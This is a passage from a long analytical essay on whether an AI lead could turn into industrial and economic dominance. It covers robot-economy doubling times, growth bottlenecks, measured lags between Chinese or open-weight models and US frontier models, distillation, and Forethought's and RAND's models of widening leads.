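| Mining and energy need more equipment, and construction takes time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. Robots and chips slow growth very little because they make up a small part of what the economy has to build. Consumption slows it much more, and the last row depends on a guess about how much people would want to save. *Part 3* instead shortens the doubling time, to between four and eight months, by removing offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need, and by bringing back older production methods that used less machinery.

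The agreement between Binder's and Forethought's estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two could share an error. Forethought credits Binder and another researcher with suggesting its first method, and both estimates rest on how much American industry produces from its present capital. Binder's contribution is to show that the answer still holds when he divides the economy into hundreds of industries that must supply one another.

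These growth rates also apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy produces too many services, such as haircuts, and too few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the transition and finds that energy production, his preferred measure of the economy's size, would take about four years to double after full automation and roughly two more to double again.

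Four years is much longer than the twelve months the follower takes to catch up in Gan's example. If the follower matched the leader's AI after a year, the leader's energy production would not yet have doubled. However, production of machinery and metals would grow sooner, and a leader that prioritized weapons would not have to wait for the whole economy to grow.

### Does the slowest task set the limit?

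Most economists expect nothing like this. Pueyo, in *When AI Takes Our Jobs*, puts their usual forecast at about half a percentage point of extra growth a year. One of their arguments is that the task that improves least limits output. This happened in software, where coding got faster but other work still held up releases.

Binder replies that workers can switch tasks. If AI can do nineteen tasks in twenty, the workers it frees can all move to the twentieth, and output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. In general, output can grow by a factor of one divided by the share of work that AI can't do, so if that share were a third, output could only triple. This also depends on whether freed workers, such as accountants, can learn the remaining task, which is more likely for tightening bolts than for repairing a chip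 factory's machinery.

A second argument is that as goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever machines can't provide, so total income may rise slowly even while factory output grows fast. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the main candidate is services that people value partly because a human performs them. Binder accepts this argument but says it doesn't affect his estimate, which counts physical output. Physical output is the right measure for a contest between countries, because expensive human services such as babysitting may hold down measured growth without reducing the number of drones a factory can make.

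In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding points to slowing innovation and the approaching end of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips. This is a good objection to the acceleration that Forethought expects, which requires costs to keep falling. It does little to weaken Binder's calculation of a yearly doubling, because Binder assumes no new technology once robots can do the work.

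History offers some support for the view that bottlenecks give way. Before the Industrial Revolution, farmland limited output because it supplied food, fuel and animal power. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on the period after 1750, when population, wages and capital all grew quickly. That growth should have made land much more expensive, but rents stayed almost flat, probably because coal and steam power had replaced much of what land provided. The change took generations, though, and even a five-year bottleneck would be decisive in a race between countries a year apart.

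### Parts, mines, permits and experience

Binder's model of maximum growth ignores trade, which is a large omission because no country makes everything a robot needs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Chinese "chokehold" on magnets, batteries and raw materials for robots and driverless vehicles. Advanced chips likewise depend on plants in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. If the United States and China stopped trading, each would have to replace what the other supplied before its factories could copy themselves.

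Some of Binder's readers worry most about chips. One argues in the comments on *Part 1* that chip plants have such long lead times that money may not speed them up. Binder answers that chips are a small part of the capital required, but concedes that one of his larger sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck. A part's cost can understate its importance, since a robot missing even a cheap essential part doesn't work.

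A billion robots working at once would need roughly 270 million H100-class chips, more than 13 times the world's stock at the end of 2025. This figure uses Binder's central estimate that a server with eight such chips could do the thinking for about 30 workers at a time, though the true number of workers could be a hundred times higher or lower. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year, it would reach 270 million in about two and a half years, so chips would be a serious limit only if their production grew much more slowly than it does now, or if other uses took most of them.

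Minerals look like less of a problem. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost has little effect. Copper is among the harder cases. In an economy ten times as large, the ore might contain 0.15 percent copper instead of today's 0.5 percent, so mines would need about three times as much equipment per tonne of copper, but manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring. Energy is a tighter limit, because cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. In *Part 4*, the shortest doubling time rises from 7 to 17 months if solar power replaces fossil fuels at present costs.

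Permits could do more damage than geology. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder presents yearly doubling as holding even under heavy regulation, but the result in *Part 1* assumes an average delay of only six months for buildings and one month for equipment. *Part 3* contains a simplified formula for such delays:

growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

An economy that could double every 11 months without delays would double only every three years if every investment took as long as an American power station, about five and a half years. Most equipment arrives much faster, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. Robots could reduce the delay by speeding up construction, though they could not speed up public inquiries.

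Physical trials take time as well. Binder argues that control is the hard part of robotics, because people have done skilled work with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and an AI able to do every remote job could operate the same arms. That makes useful robots likely soon after AGI, but doesn't ensure that they will be reliable. To learn whether a joint will last a year, engineers have to wear some out, and they can save time only by testing many at once or under heavier loads. Forethought itself expects some technologies to be delayed until industry has built the equipment for experiments.

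The public could also refuse to cooperate. The first stage requires millions of workers to accept constant monitoring, and the American dockworkers' contract shows that a union can hold off full automation for years. Binder thinks competition would defeat such resistance, because a state that banned robots would fall behind neighbours that got rich by using them. His argument is stronger in the long run than at the start, because a small permissive country would still need chips, machine tools and AI models from larger countries, which could withhold them.

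A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, fairly, that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The tables give good reason to think that today's industry could copy itself in one to two years if people allowed it and trade continued, but they can't show whether either condition would hold.

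### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

If two countries' industrial bases double at the same speed, the one that starts with four times the base is two doublings ahead. At one doubling a year, its rival needs two years to reach the larger country's starting level. Binder points out the converse, that a two-year head start means four times the production. A lead in AI and a rival's lead in industry can therefore offset each other, and the doubling time determines how large an industrial lead each year of AI lead offsets.

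| Doubling time | Head start from four times the industrial base | Industrial base that makes up for getting AGI 12 months late |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 48 months | 1.4 times the rival's |
| 12 months | 24 months | 2 times |
| 6 months | 12 months | 4 times |
| 3 months | 6 months | 16 times |

Having more factories is thus a bigger advantage than starting first only if the industrial explosion is slow. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, considers whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. By this arithmetic it could, if its industrial lead is large and doubling takes about a year or more.

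China is the obvious candidate for a country whose industrial base could make up for reaching AGI late. Tobin (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, called manufacturing China's main strategic advantage and said that its capacity covers the whole chain from materials to finished goods. If electricity is a fair measure of industrial size, China's base is nearly two and a half times America's. That lead would be equal to about 16 months of growth if industry doubled every year, enough to make up for a one-year delay, but only eight months if it doubled every six months.

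a16z's *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race* adds that robots improve with data from real use, so the country with more of them learns faster. a16z is a venture capital firm with an interest in public support for American robotics, and the fixed movements of most present robots teach an AI little. The argument would carry more weight once both countries had robots that could learn.

A limited supply of chips weakens China's position considerably. Binder's central estimate is that China's first million capable robots would need about 270,000 H100-class chips, more than three times what Huawei's Horinger site has. China could probably find that many, but later doublings would require far more chips than its own industry makes now. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the United States will prevail for this reason, although it agrees that China will be in a strong position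 if the intelligence explosion comes only in the 2030s, when China may be making significant numbers of its own chips.

Equal growth rates are also a strong assumption. If the AI leader used better designs to double its industrial base every six months while its rival took twelve, it would erase a fourfold disadvantage in two years. The rival's industrial base keeps its value only if the rival obtains the leader's later improvements as well as its first AGI.

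### Do authoritarian states build faster?

An authoritarian government can hold down consumption, overrule objectors and move workers and materials where it wants them. *Part 2* estimates that, with an average construction delay of half a year, energy production doubles in 5.3 years if the country invests 30 percent of its income and in 4.3 years if it invests 50 percent. Investing more than 70 percent brings almost no further gain, because the industries that make machinery can't absorb the money. Cutting the average delay from a year to six months saves a year and a half at the 50 percent rate, so faster permission speeds up growth more than forced saving does in the early years.

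Forced saving becomes more valuable once both economies are built for growth. Binder calculates that a country reinvesting everything would then take two years to reach twice the output of an initially equal rival that reinvested half. A democracy that felt threatened might match its rival, as democracies have done in wartime.

Government control also has drawbacks. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) explains that rulers who restrict information and seize private wealth usually damage innovation and growth, but argues that China's leaders found ways to adapt. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, however, contends that censorship and rivalry between departments spoil the data that AI needs. A listener to the Forethought podcast argued that even if advanced AI took over the calculations that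 markets perform, a planner without prices would still struggle to learn what people want. That would matter less to a government trying to multiply its output of steel and drones than to one trying to satisfy consumers.

Neither democracies nor autocracies have a clear advantage in construction times today. Data centres open almost as quickly in the United States as in the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, while Germany, another democracy, takes far longer. China leads in automated ports and factory robots, but a democracy that badly wanted to build could remove many of its delays by changing the rules, as Texas has done for grid connections.

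## How fast do rivals catch up with the leading models?

Epoch AI found that since 2023 the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. An American model has led the whole time. This gap is a capability lead, the time since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that most published gaps are of this kind, because estimating catch-up time requires assumptions about the follower's future chips, staff and help from AI.

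### What the measurements cover

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so any single model's lag is a rough estimate and averages are more useful.

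Many analysts compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, while most leading American ones do not. From January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives an earlier average of about three months, from October 2025, so the gap on this index had not been closing.

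Two government institutes run their own tests. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed work published up to November 2025, gives the best available estimate for Europe.

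| Who is behind | What the estimate covers | When | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | General ability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 |
| Open-weight models | General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, from mathematics to hacking (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 |
| Open-weight models | Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight models | Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
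| European companies' models | Review of earlier work (Negele and colleagues) | Late 2025 | 6 to 12 |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer simulations. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its tests may slightly underestimate them.

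AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its tests suggested that followers were catching up. Epoch's figure for October 2026 is near the top of AISI's newer range. The two organisations use different tests, so this may not mean the gap grew again, but there is little sign that it kept shrinking.

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the American frontier depend heavily on who chooses the benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it picked, put the model about two months behind. CAISI put it eight months behind, using benchmarks it had fixed before seeing the results, some of them not public. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On CAISI's private test of translating software into another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent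 and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, sometimes without meaning to. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting firms, which may run the open models badly. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's eight-month estimate, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

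News reports often give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These percentages can't be converted into months, and they may depend on an arbitrary zero point, as percentages calculated from CAISI's ratings do. CAISI rates GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, which is 37 percent lower. If CAISI added 1,000 to every rating, its predictions about the models would stay the same, but the gap would be 20 percent.

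A follower can be level with the leaders in one field and far behind in another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it took first place in a public ranking for web page design, ahead of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But it was far behind at hacking, which matters more in a contest between states. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also never took full control of the target when tested on 41 weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the best models did so about 20 times.

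European companies can buy American chips far more freely than Chinese companies can, yet they were at least as far behind the leading models. Factors other than chip controls therefore also hold followers back. Negele and colleagues list Europe's weaknesses, including expensive electricity, few top researchers and a small share of the world's AI investment.

American companies catch up with each other much faster. By Epoch AI's scores, first place on the index changed hands about six times between July 2025 and March 2026. It went from OpenAI to xAI in July and back in August, to Google in November, to OpenAI in December, to Google in February and to OpenAI again in March. Only Google's November lead exceeded three points, and each score's uncertainty range is about ten points wide. These companies are better described as level, with one or another slightly ahead for a few weeks or months.

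### How know-how reaches a follower

Followers keep up despite having far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. An idea that improves both sides' efficiency equally leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged, so a channel through which ideas spread helps followers catch up only if it helps them more than the leader.

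Published ideas help followers somewhat more than leaders, because followers can skip the failed experiments. Even from an announcement without details, competitors learn that a method works. After OpenAI released o1, the first "thinking" model, several competitors produced their own within months. A small academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. But leaders read followers' papers too, and Chinese companies publish a lot. Copying a method also takes time. If a training run lasts three months, a follower that fully understood a new model on its release day would still be three months behind when its own version was ready.

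Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. Epoch thinks followers gain little on net, because people move in both directions and the leaders pay more. Junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. However, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more of China's best graduates are now staying in the country.

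Followers gain most from distillation, in which a company asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't take very much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about four billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

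The savings are larger for narrow skills. Epoch compares R1 with smaller models distilled from it. A model with 32 billion active parameters scored 94 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97, and 62 percent on a harder science test where R1 scored 72. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion, scored 34 percent on the science test. Distilled models also tend to know fewer facts. Developers who want a model to work through long tasks must still train it by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power.

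Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation can explain only a small part of K3's strength, because the company did well at everything else, from data to model design. The hacking results are weak evidence either way, since a company that worked mainly on coding and left out hacking would get the same pattern without distillation.

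Stealing a model's weights would close the capability gap at once. The thief would get the whole model rather than a sample of its answers, and the owner could not cut off access. But if the leader continued at the same pace, a thief that could not develop the model further would be seven months behind again after seven months. To keep up, it would have to steal every new model or learn the methods behind them.

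ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the combined effect of all this diffusion is to cut the lead roughly in half. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind, and concludes that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely.

### How much cheaper is the second attempt?

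Repeating a known result also takes less computing power as methods improve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 result in image recognition had halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated a halving every eight months for language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At these rates, a tenfold saving would take about 53 months in image recognition and 27 months in language models.

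In some recent cases, the computation needed to match a leading model seems to have fallen much faster. By Epoch AI's figures, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after Claude's release, with about an eighth of the training computation. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months with about an eleventh of the computation, although Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

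These pairs probably exaggerate how much less computation followers need, because they compare followers that used unusually little with leaders in a hurry. xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much computation as GPT-5, which scored higher a month later. The figures also cover only the training of the model itself. They exclude the leader's spending on any model whose answers the follower used, as well as experiments, on which MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more than on their final training runs. A slower rate such as Ho's is a better guide to how fast the whole field improves. The recent pairs are closer to what a skilled follower can achieve when it knows what result to aim for and can query a model that has already reached it.

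### What would make the gap wider?

More computing power would widen the gap only slowly. ChinaTalk points out that each step in ability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, so even a large advantage in chips yields a limited number of steps. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years because China is short of chips, but is uncertain about the longer run. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

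In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in November that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chips and cracks down on distillation. That would still be within the range of the past three years.

Secrecy would weaken most of the channels through which rivals learn from the leader. A leader that stopped publishing would lose some prestige and perhaps some recruits, but rivals would have to find its methods themselves. If it also stopped selling access to its best model, they could no longer train on that model's answers. Secrecy might still only delay rivals, because researchers would continue to change jobs and talk to each other socially.

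Suppose a follower learns only from released models and is always six months behind the newest one. If the leader releases each model as soon as it is ready, its true lead is six months. If it holds each model back for six months, its lead is twelve months. The follower's own research would shorten the twelve-month lead, since it can make progress without a model to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the American lead and might lengthen it. The leader would lose sales, and its customers would start adopting each model later.

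### Leads that outsiders cannot see

In this example, comparing the two companies' public models would give a lead of six months in both cases. The error equals the difference between the two sides' release lags. Most of the gaps in the table have this weakness, including CAISI's, which is based on publicly released models.

In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, in GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a comparison of models on general sale would have left it out. GLM-5.2 later matched a model from before those jumps, but AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Followers may therefore need much longer than four months to match the leading models' next four months of progress.

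Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a research system, appears as "unreleased" in Epoch AI's list of models from May and has no score on the index. Even when a model has been released, the public version can be weaker than the one its developer can use. In their tests of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the protections that stop the American models from helping with attacks, which paying customers can't do.

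Chinese developers may also have better models they haven't released. They probably have less reason to delay releasing them, since many of them win users by publishing their best work. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish K3's weights within eleven days of launching it. But developers on both sides usually keep secret how long they take to launch a finished model, so outsiders can't calculate how much unreleased models change the gap.

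### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

A company with the best model and the most chips can use more and better AI systems to do research than its competitors can. If those systems helped it build its next model sooner, its lead could grow even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. Epoch wrote in April 2026 that the gains from such systems were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

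The index offers slight evidence that progress is accelerating. The highest score rose by 6.2 points in the seven months between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and by 5.9 points in the next five months, up to GPT-5.5 Pro. AI researchers could explain the faster pace, but so could larger data centres, and an error of two or three points in Gemini's score would be enough to eliminate the apparent acceleration.

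OpenAI, Google and xAI have repeatedly overtaken one another, and open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the leaders. This counts against the idea that a leading company's own AI has begun to multiply its progress, because that company should then have kept first place and widened its lead. The evidence is limited, however, because the leaders may all have had similar help from AI, and followers can use released models in their own research. A company whose AI sped up its work last month might also have nothing to show in public yet.

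The need to run experiments may be limiting how much AI speeds up AI research. Epoch reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and an AI system that designs one in a minute still has to wait for chips to run it. Better models could get around this limit by choosing more informative experiments and so needing fewer of them, but there is not yet good public evidence that they do this well enough to change the pace of research.

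### The case that no lead will last

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments should not give up safety rules for a lead that will soon disappear. AI is software, which spreads easily and has both civilian and military uses. Abiri's main statistic is that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If an advantage lasts only months, Abiri argues, a country that weakens its rules to gain one accepts a lasting danger for very little benefit.

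The figure is weak evidence for this argument. It comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which compared scores in a ranking based on users' votes, and those scores have the arbitrary zero point described above. More than a year after the gap had supposedly shrunk to two percent, CAISI still found DeepSeek eight months behind.

The measured lags still support part of Abiri's conclusion. A rival's model can probably do within a year what the leader's model can do today, so no country should expect to keep a particular ability to itself for long. A country can keep its overall lead for longer, as the United States has since 2023, even though China has matched one American model after another. Abiri's argument is strongest if seven months is too short for a leader to do anything decisive, which depends on how quickly it can convert new abilities into power.

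In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would allow a country to dominate the losers completely. Those who favour a race assume that a country with AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage if its competitors had no AGI. On their view, AI workers would speed up research and the economy, and the country would turn its wealth and technology into military strength. If the winner could not completely dominate the other countries, they could at least hold out together and might catch up in time.

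This objection doesn't depend on the lead being short. A country could be two years behind and still be too strong for the leader to dominate. The objection is weakest if there is an intelligence explosion, a possibility Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves list among the arguments for racing. Today's lags arose while followers could study most of the leaders' models soon after completion and people still directed the research. If AI took over the research and the leader kept the results secret, the record since 2023 would be a poor guide to how long a follower would need to catch up.

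### Equal models, unequal numbers

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. If China had a model that was as good as the best American one and needed the same computing power to run, the United States could still run about 16 copies for every Chinese copy, assuming each country used the same share of its chips. Those copies could do office work, write software or look for the next improvement in AI.

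A more efficient model would help China only temporarily. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. If that difference came entirely from computing, and only Chinese companies had the cheaper model, the ratio of American to Chinese copies would fall from 16:1 to about 6.5:1. But prices also include profit, so the real saving may be smaller. And because Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, American companies can run it on their own chips, which would bring the ratio back to 16:1.

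## When does a lead grow instead of shrinking?

A fixed delay leaves a follower slightly behind when economies grow slowly and far behind when they grow fast. Suppose a country repeats the leader's path five years later. If both grow at 2 percent a year, the follower is about 10 percent behind. If both grow at 30 percent a year, the leader produces 3.7 times as much as the follower, because it grows far more during the same five years.

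The table applies the same calculation to two delays. Seven months is the average lag of Chinese AI models, and five years is the changeover time in the opening example.

| Growth of both economies | Leader's output relative to a follower 7 months behind | Relative to a follower 5 years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 30 percent a year | 1.17 | 3.7 |
| Doubling every year | 1.5 | 32 |
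| Doubling every three months | 5 | about 1 million |

Within each row, the ratio stays constant as long as the growth rate does. A lead in output can widen further if growth keeps accelerating while the delay stays fixed, or if the lead itself helps the leader move further ahead.

Lower wages alone can delay a follower's use of robots by several years. A firm replaces a worker with a robot once the robot is cheaper. If wages in the follower's country are half those in the leader's and the cost of robots halves every three years, the follower's firms will wait three years longer, even if they could buy the same robot on the same day.

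### Why the larger economy pulls away

Forethought bases its argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world on accelerating growth. Its equation for a country's output is

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output today, t is the number of years from now and k is a constant. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment equals k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The next table follows country A, which produces 100 and grows at 3 percent a year, and country B, which produces 50 and therefore grows at 1.5 percent.

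| Years from now | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

Country B starts and ends 33 years behind Country A. Its output falls to a hundredth of A's only because A's growth accelerates.

The argument holds even if output doesn't approach infinity. In another of Forethought's examples, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If both countries later grow fast enough to double output every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

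### Why half the world's output matters

Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so we have to measure size by trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading and all other countries kept trading with each other, they would have three times its output and would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

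Forethought thinks a country that leads in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73 percent of world output, and the same rise would take China's share from a fifth to two-thirds. Britain's rise is weak support for this, because it took four centuries, began long before the Industrial Revolution and included building an empire.

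A bloc of countries starts closer to a dominant share of world output than a single country does. By Forethought's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5 percent of world output, though they would lose that majority if even Australia left.

Breaking off trade would also be expensive, because even the United States depends on foreign suppliers such as ASML. Forethought imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent, and could then outgrow the others. But if its own output fell to a third and everyone else's fell only to a half, the two sides would produce the same amount.

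Forethought suggests that a leader might accept the output it lost by separating because it would recover within weeks, which would be true if output doubled every week. At one doubling a year, Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, recovering from a threefold loss would take 19 months, longer than followers have recently needed to match a leading model. A gradual separation would reduce output less, and Forethought considers it more likely. The leader could also threaten to separate to get a trade deal that let it keep growing faster.

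Another objection is political. Members of a bloc might refuse to start because they foresee that part of the bloc could later outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

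Even a very large lead might not last if technology reached its limits, because the leader would stop growing and the others would catch up. Forethought argues that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of the solar system's energy would make its temporary lead permanent. It is much less clear whether a country with 60 percent could take nearly everything, because the others would know what was at stake and might try to stop it.

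### Could a leader stop others from copying?

Followers can also catch up by copying. In the twentieth century, Japan and then China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies that already existed. To prevent copying, a leader would have to stop rivals from distilling its models and keep its robots and chips away from foreign engineers, who can take them apart to learn how they work.

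American companies would resist a ban on selling their technology abroad. When an American firm sells a robot to a German one, both firms gain, but German engineers also learn how to make the robot. The American firm has no reason to care about that loss, because it falls on the United States as a whole. The government would have to ban many profitable sales, making the country poorer in the short run to gain a larger share of world output later.

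Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn the most by telling workers in existing foreign factories how to build better machines. German factories might build the first advanced robots, then use them to build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the German firms might also keep most of the profit.

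For these reasons, Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. It describes two ways this might happen. A small group could seize power in the United States and use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. Alternatively, the United States and its allies could extend their current chip export controls to AGI itself, to outgrow authoritarian countries. Forethought is unsure whether either would succeed.

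Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without making a sudden breakthrough. In his account, many projects advance gradually, and the leader stays ahead partly by keeping its innovations secret. Suppose rivals learn of each discovery a year after the leader makes it. At the ordinary pace of research, they are one year of progress behind. If AI makes research ten times as fast and secrets still take a year to leak, they are ten years of progress behind. Kokotajlo recognised that the argument fails if leaks also become ten times as fast.

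He later decided that his original argument had a serious flaw, because a decisive advantage becomes unlikely when many projects contribute to progress. A project that makes a twentieth of the world's discoveries can hide only that twentieth, however fast the discoveries come. Secrecy therefore helps a leader much more if it does most of the research itself.

In a later reply to Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo added that leaks would dwindle once AI did the research. Hardly anyone would know the important secrets, so there would be few people to bribe or hire, and a foreign government could not place a human spy in a company staffed by AI systems. He also thought that a leader with better AI would be harder to hack, and that people who reverse-engineered its products would still work at human speed, so a product would be obsolete by the time they had copied it.

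Davidson agreed that spying would decline but thought it accounted for little of today's copying. Followers learn more from products and public announcements, and companies would still want to sell their products. He also expected followers to have capable AI of their own. An AI system that copies a product starts with more clues than one that invents it, so he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying.

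They came closer to agreement on a very fast intelligence explosion. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead could then amount to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and conceded that a follower might not copy the leader quickly enough. But he expected software progress to run out eventually, after which the follower's AI would become as good as the leader's. If the industrial explosion still had years to run, the follower would have time to recover. Owners of essential equipment, such as ASML, could also refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait six months for a better one from the follower.

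Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast industry can grow. If factories and robots double once a year, then by the time a follower arrives six months later, the leader has only 1.4 times the industry it started with. If they double every month, it has 64 times as much. Davidson's position is stronger if growth is slower, and Kokotajlo's is stronger if it is faster.

### The four gaps in RAND's model

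Forethought's argument requires growth to keep accelerating. Sytsma built his model for RAND to find out whether a leader could also extend its lead by learning from using AI or by spending its extra income on more hardware. The model tracks two blocs and four interacting gaps between them.

| Gap | What shrinks it | What widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: how good each side's AI is | The follower copies and does its own research | The leader learns from using AI, or its AI improves AI |
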